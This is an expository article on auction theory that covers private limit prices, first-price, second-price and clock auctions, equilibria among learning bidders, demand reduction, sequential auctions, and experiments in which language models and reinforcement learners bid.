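# Learning Agents in Repeated Auctions with Private Limit Prices: Equilibria and the Effect of Communication

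## Background on auctions, private limit prices and learning bidders

In an auction, bidders compete on price for an item or a contract, and fixed rules determine who gets it and what the winner pays. Bidders who meet repeatedly can learn from earlier rounds, and software now does much of this bidding. Online advertising is the best-known case. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) puts the American market at 129 billion dollars in 2019 and notes that an auction for the same keyword can recur every millisecond. A bidding program has a value for an advertising slot to its own firm, but not to the other firms. It tries various bids and shifts towards those that earned more. The seller's revenue depends heavily on whether the bids settle at the prices competition would produce or well below them.

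### Limit prices

A buyer's limit price is the most it will pay for the item. A buyer with a limit of 7 who gets the item for 5 gains 2. At a price of 7 it gains nothing, and at 8 it loses 1. A seller's limit price is the least it will accept, normally its cost, and its gain is the price minus the limit.

The term "limit price" is common in work on laboratory markets. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2021) describes experiments, published by the economist Vernon Smith in 1962, in which each trader was given a limit price and told to keep it secret. Because Smith chose the limits, he controlled supply and demand and could work out the competitive price before anyone traded. *Methods Matter* (2020), a study of automated traders, treats such limits as a model of the client orders that sales traders carry out in real financial markets.

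Economists call a limit of this kind a private value. Information about rivals may change a bidder's bid, but not what the item is worth to that bidder. The usual contrast is with an oil lease, where a rival's geological tests would change a bidder's estimate of what the lease is worth.

### Ascending, second-price and first-price auctions

In an ascending auction, the price starts low and rises. Bidders call out the raises in the English form, while in a clock auction the price rises automatically and bidders decide only when to drop out. If two buyers have limit prices of 7 and 5, the buyer with the lower limit has no reason to stay in beyond 5 in either form, so the other buyer gets the item for about 5. The economist William Vickrey made the general point in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) that bidding stops near the second-highest value.

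Vickrey then found a sealed-bid procedure with the same result, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder in this auction can do no better than to bid its full limit. Suppose the buyer with the limit of 7 faces a rival bid of 5. Any bid above 5 wins at a price of 5, so lowering the bid from 7 to 6 saves nothing, while lowering it to 4 forgoes a gain of 2. If the rival bids 8, the buyer can win only by paying 8 and losing 1. Because the argument holds for every rival bid, economists call bidding the limit a dominant strategy.

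In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so bidders no longer have a dominant strategy. A bidder that bids its full limit gains nothing even if it wins. Bidding lower increases the gain from winning but reduces the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on the rivals. Google Ad Manager switched from second-price to first-price auctions in March 2019, which is one reason for the recent interest in programs that learn to bid. Companies and governments also use the first-price rule to buy goods and award contracts, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize. In these purchases, the lowest asking price wins, and each supplier has to judge how far above its cost to ask.

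### Equilibrium when the limits are unknown

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. When limits are private, a bidder knows only the probability distribution of its rivals' limits, so it does not know what they will bid. A strategy is therefore a rule that assigns a bid to every possible limit. These rules form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if no bidder, whatever its limit, could raise its expected gain by bidding something else.

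Vickrey solved the simplest first-price case, assuming no collusion, side payments, communication or signalling. Suppose two bidders have independent limits, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half its limit. The other has a limit of *v* and is considering a bid of *b*.

It wins if half the rival's limit is below *b*, that is, if the rival's limit is below 2*b*. The probability of that is 2*b*, as long as *b* is no more than ½ (a higher bid is wasteful, since the rival never bids above ½). A win brings *v* − *b*, so the expected gain is

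2*b*(*v* − *b*) = 2*bv* − 2*b*².

The slope of this expression, 2*v* − 4*b*, is zero at *b* = *v*/2, which is the maximum. Bidding half the limit is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid this way. For example, a bidder with a limit of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected gain of 0.32. If it bid 0.5, it would win for certain but gain only 0.3. If it bid 0.3, it would gain 0.5 with probability 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.3.

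Under the first-price rule with *N* bidders, the equilibrium bid is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the limit, so ten bidders each bid nine-tenths of their limits. The seller earns the same on average under the first-price and second-price rules. For two such bidders, the expected price is one third under both. When judging bidding software, the gap between limit and bid alone is not enough to diagnose collusion, because a bid far below the limit can be competitive.

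### The running example: limits of 7 and 5

Now suppose both bidders know the limits are 7 and 5, bids are whole numbers, and a fair coin settles ties. In a single first-price auction, bids of 5 from the stronger bidder and 4 from the weaker one are a Nash equilibrium. The table shows each bidder's average earnings from every bid it could make if the other's bid doesn't change.

| Own bid | Stronger bidder's gain (limit 7, rival bids 4) | Weaker bidder's gain (limit 5, rival bids 5) |
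|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | −2 |

If the stronger bidder instead matched the rival's bid of 4, it would gain 3 if it won the coin toss and nothing if it lost, for an average gain of 1.5 instead of 2. The weaker bidder earns nothing with any bid up to its limit, and it would lose money if it won with a higher one.

The weaker bidder's losing bid still holds the price up. If the weaker bidder dropped to 3, the stronger one would do best to bid 4. But bids of 4 and 3 are not an equilibrium, because the weaker bidder could then tie at 4 and expect to gain half a unit. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, list all the equilibria in which no bidder randomizes its bid. For limits of 7 and 5, the only one is bids of 5 and 4. They assume that nobody bids its own limit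 or more, which could never bring a gain. Without that assumption, a few other pairs, such as 6 and 5, are also equilibria.

Bids are restricted to whole numbers so that there is a smallest step between them. If bids could take any value, the stronger bidder would want to bid just above its rival, but there is no smallest number above another. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2011) shows, for two bidders who value an item at 1 and 2, that whether there is an equilibrium without randomized bids then depends on who wins ties.

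The ascending and second-price auctions also produce a price of 5, which makes it a natural competitive benchmark. Bid suppression means bids that are persistently below such a benchmark, whatever the cause. But the benchmark depends on what the bidders know. *The importance of being discrete* (2020) studies the whole-number version of the half-the-limit problem, with two bidders, evenly spread limits and no ties. This version has exactly two equilibria in which both bidders use the same rule. In the first they bid half their limit rounded down, and in the second they bid half their limit rounded up. Bidders with limits of 7 and 5 would bid 3 and 2 in the first, and 4 and 3 in the second. A winning bid of 4 is therefore competitive when limits are private, but one unit below the benchmark when they are common knowledge.

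### Why repetition adds equilibria

When the auction repeats, a strategy specifies a bid for every possible history of earlier rounds. Bidding 5 and 4 in every round regardless of history is still an equilibrium, but there are others. Suppose both bidders bid 1 and let the coin decide. The stronger one then gains 3 per round on average and the weaker one 2, compared with 2 and 0 under competitive bidding. In a single auction this could not last, because the stronger bidder would bid 2 and gain 5. In a repeated auction, it may lose the low prices of later rounds by doing so, if the rival's plan is to return to competitive bidding after any such move. A family of results called folk theorems generalizes this. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, almost any division of gains that leaves each player better off than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. These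 theorems show what patient bidders could sustain, but not which of the many equilibria a pair of learning programs would find, or whether it would find one at all.

### How a learning program chooses its bids

A reinforcement learner can learn to bid from experience without a model of its rivals. The simplest kind tracks the average gain from each possible bid. In most rounds it makes the bid with the highest average, but occasionally it picks one at random, in case a neglected bid has become better than its average suggests. After each round it updates the average for the bid it made, or for all its possible bids if the auctioneer discloses enough to work out what each would have earned. Q-learning, a common variant, also estimates how the current bid affects gains in later rounds.

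If such a learner takes the place of the stronger bidder against a rival that always bids 4, its scores approach the figures in the middle column of the table, and it settles on 5. It does not need the information that the rival's limit is 5. If each program has settled on the bid that earns it the most against the other's bid, the two bids form a Nash equilibrium, whatever information the programs started with. An equilibrium calculated from known limits can therefore serve as the benchmark for bidders who do not know each other's limits.

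That learner succeeds because its rival's behaviour does not change. Proofs that a single learner converges assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of results. This assumption fails when the rival is also learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the "moving target problem", and according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), programs that ignore it may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they often do well enough in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still starts from the fact that an agent's expected return can change while its own behaviour stays the same.

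This could happen with limits of 7 and 5, for example. While the stronger bidder bids 5, the weaker one earns zero from every bid from 0 to 4, so its scores don't favor 4 over lower bids. If it drifts down to 1, the stronger bidder will eventually learn that 2 is enough to win. The weaker bidder can then win with a bid of 3, and the price starts to climb again.

Deng and colleagues construct an example with limits of 10, 7 and 7, in which each program picks the bid with the best average payoff so far. The bidder with the highest limit always bids 7, while the other two fall into a cycle in which both bid 1 every third round. The bids in those rounds are not an equilibrium, because the winner could have paid far less, but the price stays at 7. In Cliff's simulated markets, where every trader keeps adjusting its strategy, stable periods last for hundreds of thousands of interactions and are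 followed by bursts of change.

Learners can still settle without the guarantee. Deng and colleagues study a broad class of algorithms that rarely choose bids with poor average results, and find that the outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest limit. If three or more do, the bids converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. If two do, the share of rounds in which they play an equilibrium approaches 100%, although their bidding rules may never fully settle. If only one bidder has the highest limit, as in the running example, the bids may not converge.

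Ipsen and Skoulakis prove a weaker result that covers unequal limits. Their bidders use algorithms with vanishing "swap regret", meaning that in hindsight a bidder could have gained almost nothing per round by consistently replacing one of its bids with another. The average price is then at most about three bid steps below the second-highest limit. That is only about three cents when bids are in cents, but with limits of 7 and 5 and whole-number bids, it guarantees an average price of only about 2.

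Theory also lags behind experiment. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that algorithms that adjust their bidding in small steps towards higher gains converge in experiments with first-price auctions, but that the auction violates the standard conditions that would explain this convergence.

### Fixed and redrawn limits

What a program has to learn depends on whether the limits stay the same from round to round. If they are fixed, it has one number to learn, its best bid, and the benchmark in the running example is 5 and 4. Past bids also give information about a fixed limit, since a rival that has once bid 4 probably has a limit above 4. Deng and colleagues defend the assumption of fixed limits with the example of a few large travel sites, such as Booking.com and Airbnb, that repeatedly compete for the same advertising slot about hotels.

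If each bidder draws a new limit every round, a program has to learn what to bid for every limit it might draw. The benchmark is then a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, such as bidding half the limit, which is harder to learn and often harder to calculate. When the bidders' limits come from different distributions, the equilibrium generally has no formula. Experimenters who redraw the limits therefore tend to use two bidders whose limits come from the same uniform distribution, because the equilibrium is known in that case.

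### Three tests for the same bids

Suppose two learners with fixed limits of 7 and 5 have stopped experimenting and both bid 1 in every round. These bids are not a one-shot equilibrium, because either bidder would earn more in any single round by bidding 2.

It is harder to tell whether they are part of a repeated-game equilibrium, because that depends on how each program would react if the other bid 2, which neither does. If a program would keep bidding 1, the other's deviation would be profitable in every later round too, and the low price persists only because neither program has tried bidding 2. If it would go back to competing for long enough, the deviation would lose more than it gains, and the low price can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

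A learning equilibrium is a set of learning algorithms, chosen before the first round, such that no bidder can gain by switching to a different one, whatever the true limits are. This must hold for limits of 6 and 2 as well as 7 and 5, and it includes gains and losses made during learning. Two algorithms could therefore end at the competitive bids of 5 and 4 without forming a learning equilibrium. For instance, the stronger bidder might have earned more with an algorithm that bids high until the rival stops experimenting and then bids low.

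## An ascending auction in which bidders raise up to their limits

In a clock auction for a single item, a bidder can do no better than to stay in until the price reaches its limit, whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't need to know their limits or plans. When two items are for sale or the same bidders meet again, a bidder may gain more by leaving early.

### Why a bidder should stay in until its limit

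The price starts at 0 and rises by 1 at a time. The last bidder left gets the item and pays the price at which its last rival dropped out. Suppose a buyer has a limit of 7 and the price is now 3.

If the buyer leaves, it gains 0. If it stays and plans to leave at 7, either the last rival drops out at a price below 7 and the buyer makes a gain, or the price reaches 7 and the buyer leaves with 0. Staying is therefore never worse than leaving and may be better. The same holds at every other price below 7.

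Now suppose the price has reached 8 and the buyer is still in. Staying can't earn it more than the 0 it gets by leaving now, because it will either leave later and get 0 or win and lose at least 1. Staying in until the price reaches 7 is therefore a dominant strategy.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy like this obviously dominant. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. An auction is obviously strategy-proof if every bidder has such a strategy.

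The second-price auction fails this test, even though bidding the limit is a dominant strategy there too. In Li's example, a bidder who values an item at $10 compares bidding $10 with bidding $11. The best outcome of bidding $11, winning at a price far below $10, is better than the worst outcome of bidding $10, which is losing. The bidder has to reason case by case to see that $11 is no better. For example, if a bid of $11 would win at a price of $8, so would a bid of $10. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone who can't reason this way could still recognize as dominant.

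If the bidders' limits are 7 and 5, the price stops at 5 and the weaker bidder earns nothing. It would also have earned nothing by leaving at 1, but the stronger bidder would then have paid only 1. Staying until 5 is strictly better for the weaker bidder only if its rival sometimes leaves early. A learning program that has never met such a rival has no evidence that staying until 5 is better than leaving at 1. The weaker bidder in the repeated first-price auction has the same problem.

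### When bidders call out their own raises

In the English form, the final price depends slightly on the order of bidding. Suppose the limits are 7 and 5, the opening bid is 1, and every raise is 1. If the weaker bidder opens, it makes the odd bids, up to 5, and the stronger bidder wins with 6. If the stronger bidder opens, it makes the odd bids and wins with 5, because the weaker bidder would have to bid 6 to continue. Smaller raises would bring the two prices closer together.

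Bidders can also make jump bids, which raise the price by more than the minimum. A jump saves time, but the bidder may pay more than necessary, since a smaller raise might have won. Jumping can still benefit a bidder when the minimum raise is large. Suppose the minimum is 3, the weaker bidder's limit is 5 and the stronger bidder's limit is 7. If both raise by the minimum and the weaker bidder opens with 3, the stronger one bids 6 and wins. If the weaker bidder opens with 4 instead, the stronger one would have to bid 7 and would gain nothing, so it may let the item go. The weaker bidder then gains 1, and the item goes to the bidder that values it less.

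A jump can also signal a high limit. Two bidders who often meet would save money if the one with the lower limit always left at once. Telling each other their limits would not work, because each would gain by exaggerating. A high opening bid is more convincing, since a bidder with a low limit would risk having to pay it. If a jump to 3 persuades the bidder with a limit of 5 to give up, the stronger bidder saves 2 compared with the clock auction.

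In an English auction, raising by the minimum up to one's limit is not a dominant strategy, because a rival may respond to a jump bid by dropping out. A clock auction rules out jump bids because bidders do not control how fast the price rises.

### Two items and demand reduction

Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical items with one clock, a shared price that rises until the bidders together want no more than two items. Bidder A values each item at 10. Bidder B wants only one and has a limit of 7.

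If A keeps asking for two items, B drops out at 7. A then pays 14 for items it values at 20 and gains 6. If A instead cuts its request to one item as soon as the auction opens, demand equals supply and the price stops near 0. A then gains about 10, B gains about 7 instead of nothing, and the seller receives almost nothing instead of 14.

Economists call this demand reduction. The single-item argument fails here because A's request for a second item raises the price of the first, which A could have won anyway. In a single-item auction, a bidder who leaves wins nothing, so staying in longer can't raise the price of something it would have won by leaving.

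A's best choice also depends on B's limit. If B's limit were 2, A would gain 16 by asking for both items until B left, but only about 10 by settling for one. If B's limit were 5, A would gain the same either way. A therefore has no dominant strategy and has to estimate how much B will pay. B wants only one item, so it still can't do better than staying until the price reaches 7.

When A settles also matters, because settling for one item at a price of *p* earns it 10 − *p*, which is less than 6 once the price has passed 4. A learning program that tried settling only late in the auction would learn that it wasn't worthwhile.

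Bidders in a clock auction are "straightforward" if they ask for whatever would earn them the most at current prices and ignore later rounds. *Optimal strategy against straightforward bidding in clock auctions* (2025) describes such bidding as the default assumption in the literature and notes that it is weakly dominant when there is one item. The paper looks for the best reply to straightforward rivals in auctions like the French sale of 5G licences. In the example above, B is straightforward, and A's best reply is to settle immediately.

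With several identical items and known values, both sides may see this from the start. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) cites a 2006 proof by Riedel and Wolfstetter that ending a multi-round auction in its first round can be an equilibrium for bidders. The proof covers auctions with one type of item, tiny price steps and complete information about values.

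### When the same bidders meet again

Suppose again that there is one item and the limits are 7 and 5, but the bidders now meet in a new clock auction every round. If the rival always stays until its limit, regardless of what happened before, a bidder's actions in one round cannot affect later rounds. The bidder therefore does best by maximizing its gain in the current round, which it does by staying until its own limit. Raising to the limit in every round is thus an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the bidders are.

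It is no longer a dominant strategy, though. A rival might plan to leave at 0 in the next round if the bidder leaves at 0 in this one, and leaving would then earn the bidder more than staying. Li notes more generally that when a game with dominant strategies is repeated a finite number of times, the repeated game typically has none.

Other equilibria are possible. In bid rotation, for example, the bidders take turns winning at a price of 0. The stronger bidder gains 7 every second round, or 3.5 on average, instead of 2. The weaker one averages 2.5 instead of nothing. If either bidder stays in when it is the other's turn to win, the other stays in up to its limit, and both raise up to their limits in all later rounds.

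The stronger bidder is tempted to break the arrangement when it is the weaker one's turn to win. Let *δ* be the value it places on a gain of 1 in the next round, compared with a gain of 1 now. If it leaves as agreed, it gets 0 now, 7 in the next round, 0 in the one after and so on, which is worth 7*δ*/(1 − *δ*²). If it stays, it wins at a price of 5 and gains 2 in this and every later round, which is worth 2/(1 − *δ*). Leaving is at least as good when

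7*δ*/(1 + *δ*) ≥ 2, or *δ* ≥ 0.4.

The weaker bidder has no reason to cheat, since the stronger one would outlast it and the rotation would end. Rotation is therefore an equilibrium unless the stronger bidder is quite impatient. If the stronger bidder cheats, the weaker one is still in the auction and can immediately push the price up to 5, which is one reason ascending auctions can help a bidding ring hold together.

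Even a single clock auction has more than one Nash equilibrium. Suppose the weaker bidder, whose limit is 5, plans to stay until 10, and the stronger one leaves at 0. The weaker bidder gets the item for free, and the stronger one can't do better because it could win only by paying more than its limit. This is a Nash equilibrium even though the weaker bidder's plan is weakly dominated. Staying until 10 is never better for it than leaving at 5, and is worse if the stronger one drops out between 5 and 10.

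d'Eon and colleagues saw learning programs exploit a similar threat. They had tried to limit the length of their simulated auctions by giving every bidder a negative payoff if the auction reached a fixed number of rounds. Weak bidders, which would otherwise have won nothing, could then threaten to keep bidding until that point and force stronger ones to give up an item.

### Language models in clock and sealed-bid auctions

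In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models find the dominant strategy. They have since extended the study to newer models. Three copies of the same model bid against each other, each with its own limit and an instruction to maximize expected profit. In the clock auctions, the price rose by $0.50 at a time, and each copy chose at every price whether to stay or leave. There were two versions of the clock, and bidders could see earlier exits in only one of them.

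Each bidder's private limit in these auctions was the sum of a shared amount between $0 and $29 and an individual amount between $0 and $20. The table gives the average distance between bid and limit, as a percentage of the average limit. Shah and colleagues based the human figures on published results of laboratory experiments.

| Bidders | Sealed second-price | Clock, exits shown | Clock, exits hidden |
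|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% | too few bids |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | too few bids | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | no bids | no bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | too few bids | too few bids |

The clock reduced errors in every case with enough data, most of all for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, gave the dominant strategy instead of a decision at each price, so it produced no clock bids to measure. The clock figures cover only bidders who dropped out, because the auction ends before a winner reaches its drop-out price. They could miss some bidders who were willing to bid past their limits.

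Most human errors in sealed-bid second-price auctions are bids above the limit, but all five models mostly bid too low in the sealed-bid auctions in the table. This underbidding lowers the seller's revenue even without collusion.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o improved with experience. It played 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions with new limits each round, and its prompt listed its past limits, results and profits, along with all earlier bids. In the first-price auction, its average deviation from the equilibrium bid was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In the second-price auction, the deviation rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, which was not statistically significant. They did not run this test with clock auctions or other models. GPT-4o could learn only from the record in its prompt, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its bidding rule after each result.

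*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), a follow-up, helps explain the low bids. The models wrote a short plan before each decision. In the second-price auction, the most common plan was to bid just below the limit to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

The clock helped all four models in this study, although they could not see when rivals left. Limits ranged from $0 to $49. On average, Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below its limit with sealed bids and only $0.30 below with the clock. For GPT-4o, the gap fell from $3.30 to $0.50. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved less, from $1.60 to $1.20, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was already within $0.50 of its limit with sealed bids.

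Advice in the prompt also helped with sealed bids. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when Zhu and colleagues explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. None of the 600 plans that the models wrote after this advice repeated the point. A prompt to think about what opponents might do increased the average error by $0.76. Such guesses are useless to a bidder with a dominant strategy. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and more capable models already bid close to their limits.

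Shah and colleagues also simulated an eBay-style auction in which bidders could raise their maximum bids over ten periods. The winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions when the auction ended at a fixed time, but in only 2 of 30 when a late change of leader extended it. GPT-4o therefore often delayed its final raise when rivals would have no time to respond. Bidders can't wait like this in a clock auction, because any bidder that doesn't stay in at the current price is out.

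### Why people do better with a clock

Li ran the comparison with people, using 18 groups of four in each format. Each group played ten rounds and saw all the recorded bids after every round. In the sealed second-price auction, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest limit by an average of $8.04 in the first five rounds and $4.99 in the last five. In the clock auction, the average differences were $3.19 and $1.77. Unlike GPT-4o, people in the sealed auction improved with experience, but their average difference in the last five rounds was still larger than that in the first five rounds of the clock auction.

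Li attributed the clock's advantage to obvious dominance. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, proposes that the clock also helps because, at each price, a bidder only chooses between leaving now and staying one step longer, which is an easy comparison. For example, in a sealed second-price auction with whole-dollar bids where a tie means no sale, a bidder who values the item at $3.50 should bid $4. To compare $4 with $7, it has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but to compare $4 with $3, it only has to consider a rival bid of $3. From any starting bid, a bidder can reach the best one through a series of comparisons between neighbouring bids.

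Zhang's evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, who introduced the clock's features one at a time. In one version, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed auction and the full clock auction. Letting people decide as the price rose, the feature that makes the strategy obviously dominant, accounted for another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals left accounted for almost 40%. Zhang concludes that the easier comparison matters more than obvious dominance, but acknowledges that people who watched the clock may also have learned from the feedback.

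GPT-4o did no worse when it could not see its rivals exit the clock auction, although this information seems to have helped people a lot. Describing a sealed bid as an exit point on an imaginary clock cut GPT-4o's average error from 11.8% to 6.2%, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0% to 9.3%.

### Reinforcement learners in a spectrum auction

Governments use clock auctions to sell radio licences, usually several at a time, so bidders have no dominant strategy. d'Eon and colleagues trained programs to bid in a small version of such an auction and then changed one rule.

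Two bidders competed for one full licence and four partial licences, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. Play began partway through the auction, after both had asked for three partial licences for two rounds. The price of a partial licence had risen to $7.72 million, while the full licence still cost $12 million. The full licence was now cheaper per unit of bandwidth, so each bidder might want to give up two partial licences and take the full one.

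The auctioneer could not let both do so. Total demand was six partial licences for a supply of four, and the rules did not allow demand to fall below supply, so only two requests to drop a licence could succeed. d'Eon and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them:

- **Drop by bidder.** The auctioneer puts the bidders in random order and processes all of one bidder's requests first. One bidder switches to the full licence, the other keeps its three partial ones, and the auction ends.
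- **Drop by licence.** The auctioneer puts the individual requests in random order. Most often, each bidder loses one partial licence. An activity rule stops bidders from increasing their total demand, and one partial licence does not free enough bandwidth for the full one, so neither gets it.

Each bidder had up to seven equally likely sets of values and did not know which set its rival had. d'Eon and colleagues used two learning methods. The first, a form of counterfactual regret minimization, adds up how much better each possible action would have done than the bidder's actual choices, and favours actions with high totals. The second, proximal policy optimization, adjusts a neural network in small steps towards actions that earned more.

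To check the results, they calculated how much each bidder could have gained by switching to its best reply. Of 1,000 training runs, they kept the 976 in which the bidders' possible gains totaled 0.1 or less. In 904 of these, neither bidder could gain anything, so the strategies formed an exact equilibrium. The theory does not guarantee this for auctions.

When bidders had three or more possible sets of values, dropping by licence could lead to longer auctions, higher revenue and a less efficient allocation. The programs had learned not to switch at the same time, since they might lose a partial licence and get nothing in return, so they kept competing while prices rose. When the bidders knew each other's values, the two rules produced nearly the same results.

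Simulations with straightforward bidders gave the opposite result. These bidders made the same requests under both rules, which often left a licence unsold when the auctioneer dropped by licence, so revenue was higher when it dropped by bidder. But straightforward bidding was not an equilibrium, so a regulator that relied on these simulations would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The result for learning bidders also depended on the number of competitors. With a third bidder, a fifth partial licence and larger price steps, dropping by bidder produced longer auctions, higher revenue and better allocations. d'Eon and colleagues could check only 46 of the 100 runs of the regret-based method in this larger auction. All 46 were at or very near an equilibrium, but the neural network usually did not reach one.

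The training method also affected which equilibria the programs could reach. Weak bidders could be indifferent about when to leave, so a small extra reward favoured straightforward bids when a bidder's options were otherwise equally good. The regret-based learners faced rivals that acted at random 1% of the time, to discourage equilibria that depend on perfect coordination, which would probably require illegal collusion in a real spectrum auction. The programs could not have learned to take turns, because no strategy could depend on the results of an earlier auction.

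## A series of auctions in which each bidder needs one item

When a seller auctions identical items one after another, a bidder who loses the first can still win a later one, so bidding up to the limit from the start is usually a mistake. Suppose three bidders have limits of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, each needs one item, and the seller holds two second-price auctions in a row. If all three bid their limits, the first item sells for 0.6 and the second for 0.3. The first winner could have sat out the first auction and paid 0.3 instead of 0.6 in the second.

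Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber worked out how bidders should allow for this in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding, II*, which they wrote in 1982 and published in 2000. Weber's chapter *Multiple-Object Auctions* (1983) also covers the case of private limits. One of Milgrom and Weber's examples is a sale at Sotheby's in November 1981 of seven identical leases on satellite transponders. The price fell from $14.4 million for the first lease to $10.7 million for the sixth, then rose to $11.2 million for the seventh. They suggest that many firms had told their agents to buy at any price up to a maximum, so the agents stayed in the bidding up to that maximum in every round. The regulator later annulled the sale, and when the owner offered the leases at a fixed price of $13 million, several firms that had bid more than that in the auction declined.

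### The value of waiting

Suppose there are *K* items and *n* bidders, with *n* larger than *K*. Each bidder needs one item and leaves after winning it. The limits are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and each bidder knows *n*, *K* and its own limit.

A bidder that loses an early round can still win a later one, so the most it should be willing to pay now is its limit minus the gain it expects from the remaining rounds. That expected gain shrinks as the sale goes on, because every round removes one item and one bidder. With three bidders and two items, for example, two of the three bidders will get an item, but after the first sale only one of the remaining two will. Bids therefore start low and rise, and in the last round a bidder should be willing to pay up to its limit.

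### Deriving the bids

Under the second-price rule, bidding the limit is a dominant strategy in the last round, as in any single second-price auction. For a bidder with limit *v* in an earlier round *k*, a slightly higher bid matters only if the strongest remaining rival has almost the same limit. If the bidder wins this near-tie, it pays about its own bid. If it loses, the rival leaves and the bidder, now the strongest, wins the next round. Its optimal bid in round *k* is therefore the price it would expect to pay in the next round after losing the near-tie.

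In round *k* + 1 the bidder would face *n* − *k* − 1 rivals, with limits uniform between 0 and *v*. The highest of *m* such limits averages *m*/(*m* + 1) of *v*. Let *a*ₖ be the share of its limit that each bidder bids in round *k*. Then

*a*ₖ = *a*ₖ₊₁ × (*n* − *k* − 1)/(*n* − *k*).

The share in the last round is 1. Working back from there, the intermediate terms cancel, and the second-price bid in round *k* is

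*v* × (*n* − *K*)/(*n* − *k*).

Under the first-price rule, a higher bid also costs more whenever the bidder would have won anyway. Suppose a bidder with limit *v* bids as if its limit were higher by a tiny amount *e*. If all *n* − *k* rivals have limits below *v*, it pays *a*ₖ*e* more than necessary. But it may also overtake a rival whose limit lies between *v* and *v* + *e*, and then it pays *a*ₖ*v* now instead of *a*ₖ₊₁*v* in the next round. With uniform limits, overtaking is (*n* − *k*)*e*/*v* times as likely as winning anyway. The extra cost and the saving balance when

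*a*ₖ = (*n* − *k*)(*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ), or *a*ₖ = *a*ₖ₊₁ × (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *k* + 1).

In the last round, a bidder who overtakes a rival gets an item it would otherwise have missed, so the whole limit *v* takes the place of the later price and the next share counts as 1. The terms cancel again, and the first-price bid is

*v* × (*n* − *K*)/(*n* − *k* + 1).

Milgrom and Weber give a rule that also works for other distributions. In both first-price and second-price auctions, a bidder bids its estimate of the highest limit among the bidders who will end up without an item. It makes this estimate by assuming that its own limit is the highest of those remaining in a first-price auction, or tied for highest in a second-price auction.

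### Three bidders and two items

With *n* = 3 and *K* = 2, the formulas give these bids:

| Round | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one third of the limit | half the limit |
| 2 | half the limit | the limit |

In the first-price version, a bidder with a limit of 0.6 bids 0.2 in the first round and, if it loses, 0.3 in the second. It wins the first round with probability 0.36 and gains 0.4, or wins the second with probability 0.48 and gains 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.288. In a single auction against two rivals, it would bid 0.4. If it bid 0.4 in the first round here, it would be certain to win because its rivals never bid more than 1/3 in that round, but it would gain only 0.2.

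When three limits are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest, middle and lowest average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In the first-price auctions, the bidder with the highest limit wins the first round and pays a third of that limit, or 0.25 on average. The bidder with the middle limit wins the second round and pays half of that limit, also 0.25 on average. Under the second-price rule, the first-round price is half the middle limit and the second-round price is the lowest limit, so both also average 0.25.

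The price can still change from the first item to the second. Limits of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 lead to payments of 0.3 and then 0.4 under the first-price rule, and 0.4 and then 0.1 under the second-price rule. But whatever the first price is, the second equals it on average. For example, if the first item sells for 0.3 under the first-price rule, the winner's limit was 0.9. The higher of the two remaining limits then averages 0.6, and the second winner pays half of that limit, or 0.3 on average.

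Announcing the first price doesn't change anyone's next bid. Afterwards, each remaining bidder knows that its rival's limit is uniform between 0 and 0.9, so a bid of *b* wins with probability 2*b*/0.9 instead of 2*b*. This raises every bid's chance of winning by the same factor, so half the limit is still the best bid. Milgrom and Weber call this "a bit surprising". For the second-price rule, they assume that the seller keeps prices secret, because the price is the exact bid of someone who is still competing.

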